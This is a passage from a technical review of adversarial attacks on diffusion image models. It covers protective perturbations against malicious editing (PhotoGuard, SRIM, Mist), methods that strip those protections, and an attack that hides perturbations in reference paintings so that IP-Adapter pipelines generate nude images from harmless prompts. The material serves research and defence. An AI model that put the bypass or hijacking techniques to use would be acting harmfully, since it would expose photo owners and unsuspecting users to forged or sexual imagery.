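and the last factor belongs to the encoder. If the encoder turns a small change in the pixels into a large one in the latent, an attack on the ResNet blocks benefits from that amplification. The scores of 29.89 and 33.82 therefore compare two ways of aiming a perturbation through the same encoder. To test the U-Net alone, the attacker would have to perturb the latent directly.

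But amplification can't be the whole explanation. The encoder attack in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* was designed to move the encoder's output as far as possible, yet it did much less damage than the attack guided by the U-Net's features. The direction of the change in the latent must matter as well as its size, as it did for the text embeddings in the video experiments. Most plausibly, the encoder makes the change large and the loss on the U-Net points it in a harmful direction.

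The studies also used different edit strengths. Xue and colleagues showed edits at strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, with general prompts such as "a portrait photo", while the module-by-module study used 0.7. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the picture's latent keeps about 77 percent of its amplitude at a strength of 0.3 and about 29 percent at 0.7. At 0.7 the denoiser regenerates much of the picture from the prompt and can hide the corruption in the latent, in which case the CLIP score would stay high.

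Some of that study's less prominent results fit this explanation. The study also tested InstructPix2Pix, a variant of Stable Diffusion trained to follow editing instructions, and the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both models receive the picture's latent, without added noise, as an extra input at every step. The encoder attack clearly damaged their edits more than random noise did, lowering PSNR to 9.89 on InstructPix2Pix, against 12.13 for noise, and to 14.33 on the inpainting model, against 15.95. In ordinary image-to-image editing with three versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder attack never lowered PSNR below the level for noise.

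The ranking of the modules also changes with the measure. On InstructPix2Pix, the U-Net attack did more damage by CLIP score (31.65 against 33.94 for the encoder attack), but the encoder attack did more by PSNR (9.89 against 11.87). For inpainting, the encoder attack lowered the CLIP score further (33.04 against 33.44), while the U-Net attack lowered PSNR further (13.53 against 14.33). The paper suggests that the U-Net attack may overfit when only part of the picture can change. Its claim that the ResNet blocks are the weakest module holds for image-to-image editing with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not for every task it tested.

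### Removing the encoder

Some diffusion models have no autoencoder and denoise pixels directly. They offer a cleaner test of the denoiser, and Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, compared three of them with three latent models. They applied the semantic loss to each model and replaced the latent with pixels where there was no encoder. The table shows the FID of the edited pictures:

| Model | Works on | No attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
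|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Latents | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The smallest perturbation budget more than doubled Stable Diffusion's FID, while the largest had almost no effect on the pixel-space models. LPIPS rose by at most 0.06 for the pixel-space models, compared with 0.46 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. DiT, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, was also vulnerable, so the U-Net does not explain the difference in vulnerability.

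The comparison has weaknesses. The pixel-space models have no encoder, but they also differ from the others in resolution and training data. Stage I of DeepFloyd IF works at only 64 by 64 pixels. Stage II is guided by a small version of the picture that the attack left unaltered, which probably made the damage easier to repair. Guided Diffusion lacks this advantage but was just as hard to attack.

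Xue and Chen attribute the difference to noise. A denoiser is trained on inputs with random noise of every strength, so a small extra disturbance has little effect on it. Suppose a perturbation changes a pixel by 0.06 and an encoder turns this into a latent change of 0.6. At a step where ᾱₜ is 0.5, the software multiplies either change by 0.71 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. The pixel change shrinks to 0.04 and almost disappears in the noise, but the latent change is still 0.42.

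They also used diffusion models for purification, adding a little noise to a perturbed picture and then denoising it. Edits of pictures with an AdvDM perturbation had an FID of 297. Purification with DeepFloyd IF lowered this to 161, about the same as for unperturbed pictures (166). Purification with a latent diffusion model left it at 300, because that model has its own encoder and the perturbation corrupted the latent it produced too.

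In September 2025, Yang, Cao and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, repeated the direct attack on the latent for a different task, using DreamBooth to fine-tune a model on a few pictures of one person or object. Stable Diffusion 2.1 picked up some of the perturbed latents' odd style but suffered little further damage. The researchers conclude that attacks are much weaker without gradients from the encoder.

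This evidence is weaker than it appears. It consists of example pictures, and the direct attack on the latent had a budget of 16/255, the same number that such attacks usually allow in pixels. If a pixel attack can move the latent ten times as far as that, the direct attack was far more constrained. The earlier trials by Xue and colleagues are better evidence because they used larger budgets.

Yang and colleagues also examined how a perturbation moves through a pixel-space U-Net by attacking 200 pictures and comparing each block's output with its output for the clean picture. The outputs barely differed in the first half of the network, differed most midway through the second half, and converged again by the end. They suggest that the U-Net's skip connections, which carry early signals directly to later layers, suppress the perturbation.

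An attacker might therefore do better by targeting the network's internal features than by targeting its final prediction. In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) took this approach. They report that their attack works against image editing with pixel-space models and that its results on latent models are comparable to those of existing attacks. In a conference poster, Shih and colleagues accept that pixel-space diffusion can resist pixel-level attacks but locate a weakness in the denoiser's feature space. They find the perturbations using an autoencoder that is not part of the model under attack, so these perturbations may differ in size and kind from the ones Xue and Chen tested.

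Two variables run through these experiments, the point where the perturbation enters and the quantity that the loss measures:

| The perturbation enters through | Loss on the predicted noise | Loss on features inside the U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, then an encoder | Strong (Xue and colleagues) | Strong (*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*) |
| The latent directly | Weak (Xue and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | No result in these studies |
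| Pixels, with no encoder in the model | Weak (Xue and Chen) | Effective, according to Shih and colleagues |

The left column is good evidence that the encoder accounts for most of the damage in the usual attacks. It does not show that denoisers are robust in general, because every weak result comes from the same kind of loss. The missing experiment is to perturb Stable Diffusion's latent directly, using a loss on the ResNet features and limiting the latent change to the size a pixel attack produces.

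### Posterior collapse and shared autoencoders

If the encoder is the main weakness, an attacker should be able to ignore the rest of the pipeline. *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (Guo, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses only the encoder, which holds 3.39 percent of the model's parameters. The attacker doesn't need the denoiser, the text encoder or the prompt.

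The attack is named after posterior collapse, a fault that can occur in training a variational autoencoder. The encoder produces a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for each number in the latent, instead of a single value. Training rewards it for keeping these distributions close to a standard normal distribution and for preserving the picture. If the first reward dominates, the encoder gives nearly the same output for every picture, and the latent no longer carries information.

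Guo and colleagues cause a similar collapse in a finished encoder by altering the picture. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the encoder's output and a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v:

L = ½ · Σᵢ ( (σᵢ² + μᵢ²)/v − 1 + ln(v/σᵢ²) )

They set v to 0.00000001. For a mean of 0.5, the term μᵢ²/v is then 25 million, while the logarithm's magnitude is usually below 20, so lowering the loss mostly means pushing every mean and variance towards zero. This is close to using the textural loss with an empty latent as the target. The attacker doesn't have to choose a target picture, and the same goal works for any photograph.

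The attack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16 brightness levels and 40 iterations. The five editing prompts included an empty one, "add some snow" and a request for a watercolour. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the LPIPS distance between the edits of attacked and clean pictures was 0.60 to 0.64, depending on the prompt. PhotoGuard, the next best attack, reached 0.55 to 0.58, and AdvDM reached 0.50 to 0.53. In this test PhotoGuard also targeted only the encoder. Both encoder attacks therefore beat AdvDM, which targets the denoiser's loss, on every prompt.

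FID gives a different ranking. The posterior-collapse attack had the highest score for only one of the five prompts, the one about snow. For three prompts it had the lowest score of the five methods, which suggests that its pictures looked less broken. An editing model that receives a nearly empty latent may generate a new scene that looks fairly natural but is very different from the user's photograph. Guo and colleagues also compared their method with the loss-raising version of score distillation, although participants in Xue and colleagues' survey had preferred the loss-lowering version.

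Guo and colleagues computed the perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder, and the same perturbations also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL. They describe Stable Diffusion 2.0's autoencoder as a fine-tuned version of the earlier one. Their attack ranked first among the five methods on all five image measures, but they rescaled each measure so that the best method scored 1, which hides the size of its lead.

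Sharing an autoencoder helped the attacker here, but it could also help defenders. One hardened encoder could protect many pipelines if it produced the same latents as the original encoder for clean images. If its latents differed, developers would have to retrain their denoisers.

### Transfer between models and prompts

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* incidentally tests the effect of sharing encoders. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a CLIP score of 30.60 under an encoder attack computed on version 1.4, 30.65 under one computed on version 1.5 and 30.62 under one computed on version 2.1 itself. The encoders were so similar that it made no practical difference which model the attacker had.

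Perturbations that targeted the U-Net transferred less evenly. These are the CLIP scores:

| Attack computed on | Tested on SD 1.4 | Tested on SD 1.5 | Tested on SD 2.1 | Tested on InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 30.93 | 31.40 | 29.13 | 33.70 |
| SD 1.5 | 29.73 | 29.89 | 28.48 | 33.30 |
| SD 2.1 | 33.85 | 33.94 | 27.98 | 33.90 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 34.08 | 34.02 | 30.52 | 31.65 |
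| None (random noise added) | 34.05 | 34.18 | 31.77 | 33.98 |
| None (clean picture) | 34.54 | 34.74 | 32.03 | 34.45 |

An attack on version 1.5 worked well on 2.1, but an attack on 2.1 affected 1.5 little more than random noise did. If the damage came only from the encoder amplifying the perturbation, the attack should have transferred equally well in both directions, so the asymmetry is evidence that the encoder is not solely responsible. Optimizing against version 2.1's U-Net evidently shifted the latent in directions that affected that denoiser but not the older one.

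The paper concludes that Stable Diffusion 2 inherited the weaknesses of version 1 and added new ones, making newer models more vulnerable. The scores do not support the claim that newer models are more vulnerable. Version 2.1 starts from a lower score on clean pictures, and the worst white-box attack on it, which targeted the layer before the decoder, lowered its score by 4.42 points, compared with 4.85 for the worst attack on version 1.5.

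The attacker does not need to know the user's exact prompt either. For each photograph, the program computed a perturbation with one of the five prompts and tested it with the next. With these mismatched prompts, the U-Net attack lowered the CLIP score to 28.27, a larger drop than with matching prompts (29.89), though the paper treats the two results as similar. The prompts for each photograph all described the same main objects, so the test does not show what would happen with an unrelated prompt.

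### Resizing, compression and noise

The same study tested three simple treatments of the attacked picture before editing. They brought the CLIP score closer to the clean value of 34.74 by very different amounts:

| Treatment before editing | Encoder attack | U-Net attack | Attack on the layer before the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.82 | 29.89 | 33.17 |
| Random resizing and padding | 33.94 | 33.84 | 33.92 |
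| JPEG compression | 34.11 | 30.75 | 33.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.84 | 30.75 | 33.39 |

Random resizing and padding undid about four-fifths of the U-Net attack's effect on the CLIP score, while JPEG compression and noise each undid less than a fifth. A perturbation depends on exact pixel positions, which resizing and padding change. JPEG compression raised the FID of the U-Net attack from 206.3 to 234.8, so the pictures may have looked worse even though they matched the prompt slightly better.

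Xue and colleagues also found that a geometric change, cropping a fifth of the picture and enlarging the rest, was more useful than JPEG compression or a filter called Adv-Clean. None of the three treatments fully restored the edits in their examples. Guo and colleagues report that their attack withstood Adv-Clean better than competing attacks did, but when the images were slightly blurred, it outperformed them on every measure only after it was adapted.

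The module-by-module study did not apply the treatments to clean pictures, so it is uncertain how well resizing works. After resizing and padding, the scores for the three attacks were within 0.1 of each other and about 0.9 below the clean score. They had been almost four points apart before treatment, so much of the remaining loss may come from the resizing and padding.

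## Protecting photographs from image editors that resize their input

The owner of a photograph can add a protective perturbation to it before posting it, but most image editors resize every upload, and resizing can remove much of the perturbation. The owner can't control how much the photograph is shrunk, because that depends on which editor a stranger uses.

### PhotoGuard's two attacks

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard, which offers two ways of computing the perturbation δ. The encoder attack solves

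minimise ‖ E(x + δ) − z* ‖² while no pixel changes by more than ε

where E is the image encoder and z* is the latent of a plain grey picture. The denoiser then receives a latent that resembles the grey picture's. The diffusion attack replaces the encoder with the whole editing process f, and the target latent with a target image x*:

minimise ‖ f(x + δ) − x* ‖²

In one example, a user asks an editor to turn a photograph of two men at a tennis match into a wedding scene. The encoder attack spoils the result with visible flaws, but the men still wear wedding suits. With the diffusion attack, the suits don't appear, because that attack was also computed to suppress the prompt's influence.

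Computing the diffusion attack's gradient through every denoising step took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so Salman and colleagues used only a few steps. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) later measured both attacks. The encoder attack took 8 seconds and 6.5 gigabytes of memory per picture, and the diffusion attack took 212 seconds and 30.8 gigabytes. Without a graphics card, the encoder attack took about 5 minutes and the diffusion attack about 45.

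The diffusion attack takes more computation than the encoder attack, and it is doubtful whether it protects photographs much better. Over 60 edits, Salman and colleagues measured an FID of 168 for the diffusion attack, 131 for the encoder attack and 83 for random noise. But when Lee and colleagues tested real photographs, the encoder attack changed the edits more, with an LPIPS of 0.605 against 0.544 for the diffusion attack.

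### How shrinking weakens a perturbation

Protections like these are usually computed at the size the editor works with, often 512 by 512 pixels, but the photographs people share are much larger. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the posterior-collapse attack, studied photographs at close to their original size. A shared photograph typically has 10 to 30 megapixels, and an editor shrinks it to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels before encoding it. For a 12-megapixel photograph, the factor s by which each side shrinks can be anywhere from roughly 1.7 to 7, and the owner doesn't know which value will apply.

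Projected gradient ascent moves each pixel up or down by a fixed step, with little correlation between neighbours, so a perturbation computed at full size looks much like white noise. Shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels, so these random changes mostly cancel. An ideal resize that shrinks each side by a factor of s reduces the noise's mean squared change per pixel to 1/s² of its original value.

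Suppose every pixel changes by 4 brightness levels, up or down at random, which gives an energy (mean squared change) of 16. At s = 2, each new pixel averages four old ones, so the energy falls to 4, a quarter of the original, and the typical change falls to 2 levels. At s = 4, each new pixel averages sixteen old ones, so the energy falls to 1, a sixteenth of the original, and the typical change falls to 1 level.

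Much of the remaining energy in white noise is also wasted, because it is spread over all frequencies, including those that barely affect the edit. Guo and colleagues added noise to eight photographs, one frequency band at a time, and found that coarse patterns changed the edits of FLUX.2-klein the most, while the finest patterns had little effect.

On 2-megapixel photographs, a perturbation computed at full size changed the edit by an LPIPS of 0.157 with no shrinking (s = 1), 0.077 at s = 2 and 0.044 at s = 3, where a higher LPIPS means more disruption. The effect was small even before shrinking. Its decline is closer to that of the typical pixel change, which falls as 1/s, than to that of the energy. A 1/s decline from 0.157 would give 0.079 at s = 2 and 0.052 at s = 3.

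### Why averaging over sizes leaves gaps

An owner could instead compute the perturbation on a one-megapixel copy and enlarge it to fit the original. The enlarged pattern is coarser and survives shrinking better, but only up to a limited shrink factor. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels in the original repeats every 8 pixels after shrinking by a factor of s = 2. At s = 8 it repeats every 2 pixels, the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, and any further shrinking erases it.

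The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the program picks a random size and improves the perturbation for that size, which over many steps raises the average effect. But a perturbation with a high average can still fail at some sizes. One that scores 0.5 at four sizes and 0.1 at a fifth averages 0.42, while one that scores 0.4 at all five averages 0.40. The first therefore ranks higher under EOT, even though it offers almost no protection at the fifth size.

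Protection tends to be weakest at the largest and smallest sizes. A pattern of medium coarseness affects the editor at many sizes, but one suited to an extreme size works at few others. In a simplified model of the editor, Guo and colleagues prove that maximising the average squared effect puts all the pattern's energy into a single frequency. If the range of sizes is wide enough, that frequency has no effect at one end of the range.

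### Optimising for the weakest size

Their method, SRIM (scale-robust immunization), tries to raise the lowest score instead. It measures the effect at each size by the relative change in the latent:

D(s) = ‖ E(Rₛ(x + δ)) − E(Rₛ(x)) ‖ / ‖ E(Rₛ(x)) ‖

where Rₛ shrinks the picture by s. The goal is to make the smallest D(s) in the range as large as possible.

SRIM spaces a set of sizes, called anchors, across the range, each about 1.4 times the last. A 12-megapixel photograph gets six. The program tries each anchor once and keeps a running average rₖ of the latent change at anchor k. It then picks anchors at random, with probability proportional to exp(−rₖ/0.1), so an anchor with an average of 1.4 is picked about 2.7 times as often as one with 1.5. After each pick, the program shrinks the photograph, takes one gradient step to increase D(s) and updates the average. It also varies the chosen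 size by up to about 10 percent and switches between three resizing filters, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact resize.

Because each step encodes only one shrunken copy, the running time stays close to EOT's. A 17-megapixel photograph took 176 seconds on a 48-gigabyte card, against 134 to 155 seconds for the EOT methods. Processing a smaller photograph at full size took 57 minutes, and most of the others exceeded the card's memory at full size.

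The main test used 160 photographs with a median size of 11.3 megapixels, two editing instructions and a budget of 4/255. These are the LPIPS scores on the 4-billion-weight version of FLUX.2-klein:

| Protection | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 6 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack, computed at one megapixel | 0.186 | 0.164 | 0.131 | 0.097 | 0.077 |
| Mist with EOT | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.274 | 0.192 |
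| SRIM's loss with EOT | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.466 |

SRIM's lowest score is 2.4 times that of Mist with EOT, the strongest earlier protection. The protection in the same photographs also worked against the 9-billion-parameter klein and FLUX.2-dev, because all three editors share an autoencoder. SRIM's lowest scores were 0.450 on klein and 0.386 on FLUX.2-dev, compared with 0.184 and 0.166 for Mist with EOT.

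Most of this gain comes from the loss. Replacing Mist's loss with SRIM's, while still averaging over sizes, raised the lowest score from 0.192 to 0.382. Choosing sizes differently raised it further to 0.463, but this second gain depends on the result at s = 8. For a photograph of the median size, the range given to SRIM and EOT ends near s = 6.7, so s = 8 is outside the range for both. Between s = 2 and s = 6, EOT with SRIM's loss has a slightly better lowest score on this editor than SRIM (0.473 against 0.463).

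Tracking the weakest size also seems to add little. On 40 photographs, the lowest score was 0.406 when anchors were picked almost evenly, 0.398 with the default setting, and 0.360 with EOT. Guo and colleagues credit most of the gain to the evenly spaced anchors, which give the extreme sizes as much weight as the middle ones.

SRIM's perturbations are also more visible than Mist's when a viewer shrinks the photograph to one megapixel, although both use the same budget. At equal visibility, SRIM still scored about twice as high as the best earlier method (0.341 against 0.159). The comparison left out protections that attack the denoiser because they require computing gradients through a transformer with 4 to 32 billion weights.

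### Are transformers harder to fool than U-Nets?

FLUX.2's denoiser is a transformer, and Lee and colleagues report that protections tend to work less well on transformers than on U-Nets. They designed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an owner can add to any picture without further computation. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with captions, so that Stable Diffusion 1.5's cross-attention responds as if every picture contained a chosen subject, such as a tiger. They then tested it and both PhotoGuard attacks on other models. The scores are again LPIPS distances between edits:

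| Protection, computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SD 1.5 (U-Net) | SD 2.0 (U-Net) | SD 3 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.584 | 0.634 | 0.452 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 0.552 | 0.611 | 0.465 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.606 | 0.660 | 0.467 |

All three did worse on Stable Diffusion 3, but the transformer may not be the reason, because the perturbations also had to transfer to a new autoencoder. Stable Diffusion 2.0 has a fine-tuned version of the old one.

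Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 3 itself give a fairer comparison. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a protection as successful if two vision-language models both judged that the edit didn't follow the instruction or was badly degraded. PhotoGuard's encoder attack succeeded on 63 percent of edits by Stable Diffusion 3, which is a transformer, and 75 percent of those by InstructPix2Pix, which has a U-Net. With new instructions the rates were 54 and 51 percent, so the transformer was no longer harder to protect photographs from. Perturbations computed on InstructPix2Pix succeeded on only 37 percent of edits by Stable Diffusion 3.

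*SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closed most of the remaining gap by attacking the predicted final edit. The attack takes an early denoising state, creates several random variations of it and estimates the final edit from each in one step. The perturbation then pushes those estimates away from the edit of the clean picture. The success rate was 90 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 94 percent on InstructPix2Pix, or 85 and 91 percent with new instructions. A transformer alone therefore seems to offer little resistance if the photograph's owner can compute the perturbation on it, and not knowing which model an editor will use is a bigger problem.

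### Purification and the case against protection

Someone who wants to edit a protected picture can try to clean it first. Within two months of PhotoGuard's release, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that ordinary compression could defeat its encoder attack. Guo and colleagues tested several such treatments on the shrunken photographs. The table gives the lowest LPIPS over three sizes:

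| Treatment after shrinking | SRIM | Mist with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Pass through FLUX.2's autoencoder | 0.400 | 0.143 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.284 | 0.113 |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 0.150 | 0.101 |
| Noise of 4/255, then JPEG | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Noise of 8/255, then JPEG | 0.077 | 0.070 |

SRIM stayed ahead throughout, as the paper claims, but its lead is of little use in the last row. JPEG compression at quality 75, an ordinary setting for saving photographs, removed more than 60 percent of SRIM's effect on its own, and stronger noise followed by JPEG removed about 80 percent.

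These tests did not include diffusion-based purifiers, which add noise to a picture and then denoise it. Yang and colleagues explain that it is hard to design a perturbation that survives this process because the purifier's output varies randomly by much more than the protected picture differs from the clean one. Their method, AntiPure, therefore tries to make the purifier distort the picture. They concede that it cannot disrupt a picture's structure as thoroughly as attacks on fine-tuning do, and aim to make misuse harder.

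Lee and colleagues tested their universal perturbation against four purifiers and measured the CLIP similarity between each edit and the original photograph. The similarity was 0.744 without protection and 0.673 with it. A purifier that adds noise and then runs an upscaling model raised it to 0.723, recovering about 70 percent of the loss. Another diffusion-based purifier reached only 0.683, but a user can try several purifiers and keep the best result.

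Artists use Glaze and Mist to prevent forgers from imitating their style with a model fine-tuned on their pictures. Both tools target the encoder, so that the latents of a protected picture decode to an image in a different style. The most thorough case against tools of this kind is *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, the last of which targets the denoiser.

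Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze's protection weakened even before they tried to remove it, when they used a standard Hugging Face fine-tuning script that differed slightly from the one in Glaze's original evaluation. They then tested four ways of getting around the protections of three tools, including Glaze. Three of these methods only process the pictures before fine-tuning and need no knowledge of the model. For ten artists, paid online workers compared the resulting imitations with ones based on unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues conclude that all three tools are easy to bypass, and that the best imitations can match those made from unprotected pictures.

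The workers were not artists, and artists might have noticed differences that the workers missed. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. The researchers argue that ordinary viewers matter too, because they are potential customers.

The study's broader objection, which would apply even to a much better tool, is that artists have to act first and cannot change the protection on a picture once someone has downloaded it. A forger can keep the copy and wait for a new purifier or model. Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to counter the methods in the study, but an update cannot protect copies that people have already saved.

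*LightShed* (2025) exploits the public availability of protection tools. An attacker can run a tool on ordinary pictures to produce pairs of clean and protected versions, then train a network to recognise the difference. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed reconstructs the perturbation in a new picture and subtracts it, and this works well on several kinds of protection, including Glaze's. The paper attributes this success to the perturbations being more regular than natural images. A universal perturbation seems especially vulnerable because the same pattern appears in every picture. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reverse-engineering and respond that their method can generate many different patterns.

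*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that general-purpose models can remove protections without specialised training, and uses FLUX to do so. If so, an image generator can remove a picture's protection as well as edit the picture, and better generators may also be better at removing protections.

### Is raising the cost enough?

Salman and colleagues do not claim that PhotoGuard would stop every forgery. They point out that people could already fake pictures with Photoshop, and that diffusion models made it easier. On this view, a protection would be worthwhile if convincing fakes once again required skill and effort. They also argue that the companies that build the models, rather than individual users, should provide and support the protection.

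This is a reasonable goal even if a purifier can defeat the protection in the laboratory, because many people who misuse an editor may upload a photograph, get a poor result and give up. But the older protections do badly even by this standard, since the editor's automatic resizing removes much of their effect. SRIM solves this problem for editors whose encoders are public. Its remaining weakness is that the owner needs minutes of computing on a powerful graphics card to protect each photograph, while someone who wants to edit it can weaken the protection by saving it as a JPEG.

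The owner may also lack access to the encoder. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that users can reach most of the strongest editors only through an online interface, and proposes perturbations that trigger the service's moderation. It is unknown whether SRIM's perturbations transfer to such closed editors.

LPIPS scores measure only how much two edits differ, so they can't establish whether protection made an edit fail. Dong and colleagues give the example of an instruction to turn a woman into a witch. The edit of the unprotected photograph gave her heavy make-up, and the edits of two protected versions gave her a pointed hat. The protected edits looked quite different from the first but still followed the instruction. Checking whether an edit follows the instruction is a better test, and the vision-language models that did this agreed with human judges 74 percent of the time, almost as often as the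 humans agreed with one another (76 percent). However, Dong and colleagues do not report how often edits of unprotected photographs fail the same test, so part of each protection success rate may reflect the editor's ordinary mistakes.

A trial with people would be more informative. Researchers could give volunteers protected and unprotected photographs at full size, a harmless edit to make and a free choice of current editors, including closed ones. They would record how many volunteers produced an edit that independent viewers found convincing, how long the volunteers took and how many gave up. One group would work without help, and another would be told that purifiers exist. If protection stopped many in the first group, it would be useful against casual misuse even if the second group easily got past it. If both groups succeeded about as quickly as with unprotected photographs, the claim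 that protection makes editing harder would be wrong. Repeating the trial a year later with the same files would show how long the protection lasts.

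## Adversarial reference images in image prompt adapters

An image editor modifies the picture a user uploads, whereas an image prompt adapter uses it as a reference for a new picture with the same style, face or garment. The reference image enters the pipeline through a different encoder, which an attacker can also exploit. The attacks in this section make the pipeline produce sexual or disturbing content that the user didn't request, rather than spoiling the result.

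### How IP-Adapter combines words and pictures

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, found a way to add reference images to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing its weights. A public CLIP image encoder, also frozen, reduces the reference image to a single vector. A small trained network turns this vector into four, each as long as a text vector. Every cross-attention layer in the denoiser gains a second cross-attention for the image vectors, and the layer adds the two outputs:

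output = Attention(Q, K, V) + λ · Attention(Q, K′, V′)

K and V come from the prompt, K′ and V′ come from the reference image, and both branches use the same queries Q from the latent. The weight λ sets the strength of the reference image. Setting λ to 0 recovers the original model, and Ye and colleagues use λ = 1 when there is no text prompt.

The text and image branches each have their own softmax, so the image branch always contributes its full output, multiplied by λ. In a single shared attention, the weights on text tokens and image vectors would together sum to 1, and a long prompt could leave little weight for the image.

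The adapter has only 22 million trainable weights and also works on custom models that hobbyists have fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so many pipelines use the same encoder. A later "grid" version replaces the single vector with features for different parts of the picture, so the output imitates the reference more closely. Versions for faces add a face recognition network.

### An ordinary user as the victim

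In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) describe an attack they call hijacking, because the user carries it out unknowingly. Suppose a user wants a harbour scene in the style of a famous painting and downloads one of the many copies online, unaware that an attacker uploaded it with an invisible perturbation. When the user submits it with a harmless prompt, the service generates a nude.

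The user will probably blame the service, since both the painting and the prompt look innocent. An output filter hides the image but doesn't solve this problem, because the user still learns from the refusal that the service made something forbidden out of an ordinary painting. The attacker can reach more people by uploading more copies.

Ordinary users are harder to trick into submitting adversarial prompts than adversarial images. Chen and colleagues reviewed prompts from earlier attacks and found that most contained nonsense words or openly sexual terms, which a user would notice before pasting them.

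Chen and colleagues did not test whether people would choose the doctored copies or whom they would blame, so the social part of the attack is an assumption. They point out that in February 2024 Google stopped its image generator from depicting people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. That episode shows that bad outputs can embarrass a provider, but nobody had tampered with the users' inputs.

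### Why access to the encoder is enough

The attacker adjusts a harmless picture, within a perturbation budget, until the encoder's output resembles its output for a forbidden picture. The adapter and the denoiser receive only that output, so they respond much as they would to the forbidden picture. This grey-box attack requires the encoder's public file, but not the user's prompt or the weights of the adapter and denoiser, and the attacker never has to run the denoiser. Eight of the twelve pipelines that Chen and colleagues tested use the same CLIP encoder, ViT-H/14.

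The attack works better on pipelines that copy reference images more faithfully, so more accurate adapters will tend to be more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues also tried an older style adapter, which produced nudity in 12.6 percent of images from altered paintings. Even with the forbidden picture itself as the reference, the figure was only 15.6 percent, so the low rate came from poor copying rather than from robustness. With Stable Diffusion Image Variations, a model fine-tuned to take images instead of text, the rates were 95.3 percent for altered paintings and 98.4 percent for the forbidden picture.

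### Paintings, faces and clothes

The main test paired 20 paintings with 50 prompts, giving 1,000 images for each setting. The table shows the percentage of these images that Stable Diffusion's safety filter classified as sexual. The attack budget was 8/255 except in the last column.

| Pipeline and adapter | Clean painting, λ = 1 | Altered, λ = 0.25 | Altered, λ = 0.5 | Altered, λ = 1 | Altered, λ = 1, budget 2/255 |
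|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, single vector | 4.5 | 21.7 | 86.5 | 95.3 | 55.5 |
| SD 1.5, grid | 7.0 | 6.6 | 69.8 | 94.6 | 49.2 |
| SDXL, single vector | 4.7 | 1.6 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 42.0 |
| SDXL, grid | 3.6 | 1.1 | 49.6 | 95.8 | 45.9 |
| Kolors, grid | 3.6 | 1.1 | 46.6 | 77.0 | 20.7 |

At a weight of 0.25, the attack barely worked except on one pipeline. A user who raises the weight to get closer to the painting's style also strengthens the attack. At full weight, even a change of two brightness levels per pixel, a quarter of the main budget, affected a fifth to a half of the images.

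A second detector, NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, gave lower figures. At full weight, it found nudity in 54 to 81 percent of the images generated from altered paintings and in at most 2 percent of those from clean ones. These figures may be too low, because NudeNet often misses small or badly drawn bodies and image quality fell as the weight rose.

Chen and colleagues tested a face-swapping attack whose target was a frightening comic-book skull, and scored how closely the swapped face matched the target's identity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, unaltered faces scored 0.05 and altered faces scored 0.61, about the same as the skull picture itself (0.58). Adapters with both a CLIP encoder and a face recogniser were harder to attack through one encoder alone. On one of these adapters, with settings that gave the face recogniser most of the influence, a perturbation aimed at the face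 recogniser scored 0.37 and one aimed at CLIP scored 0.06.

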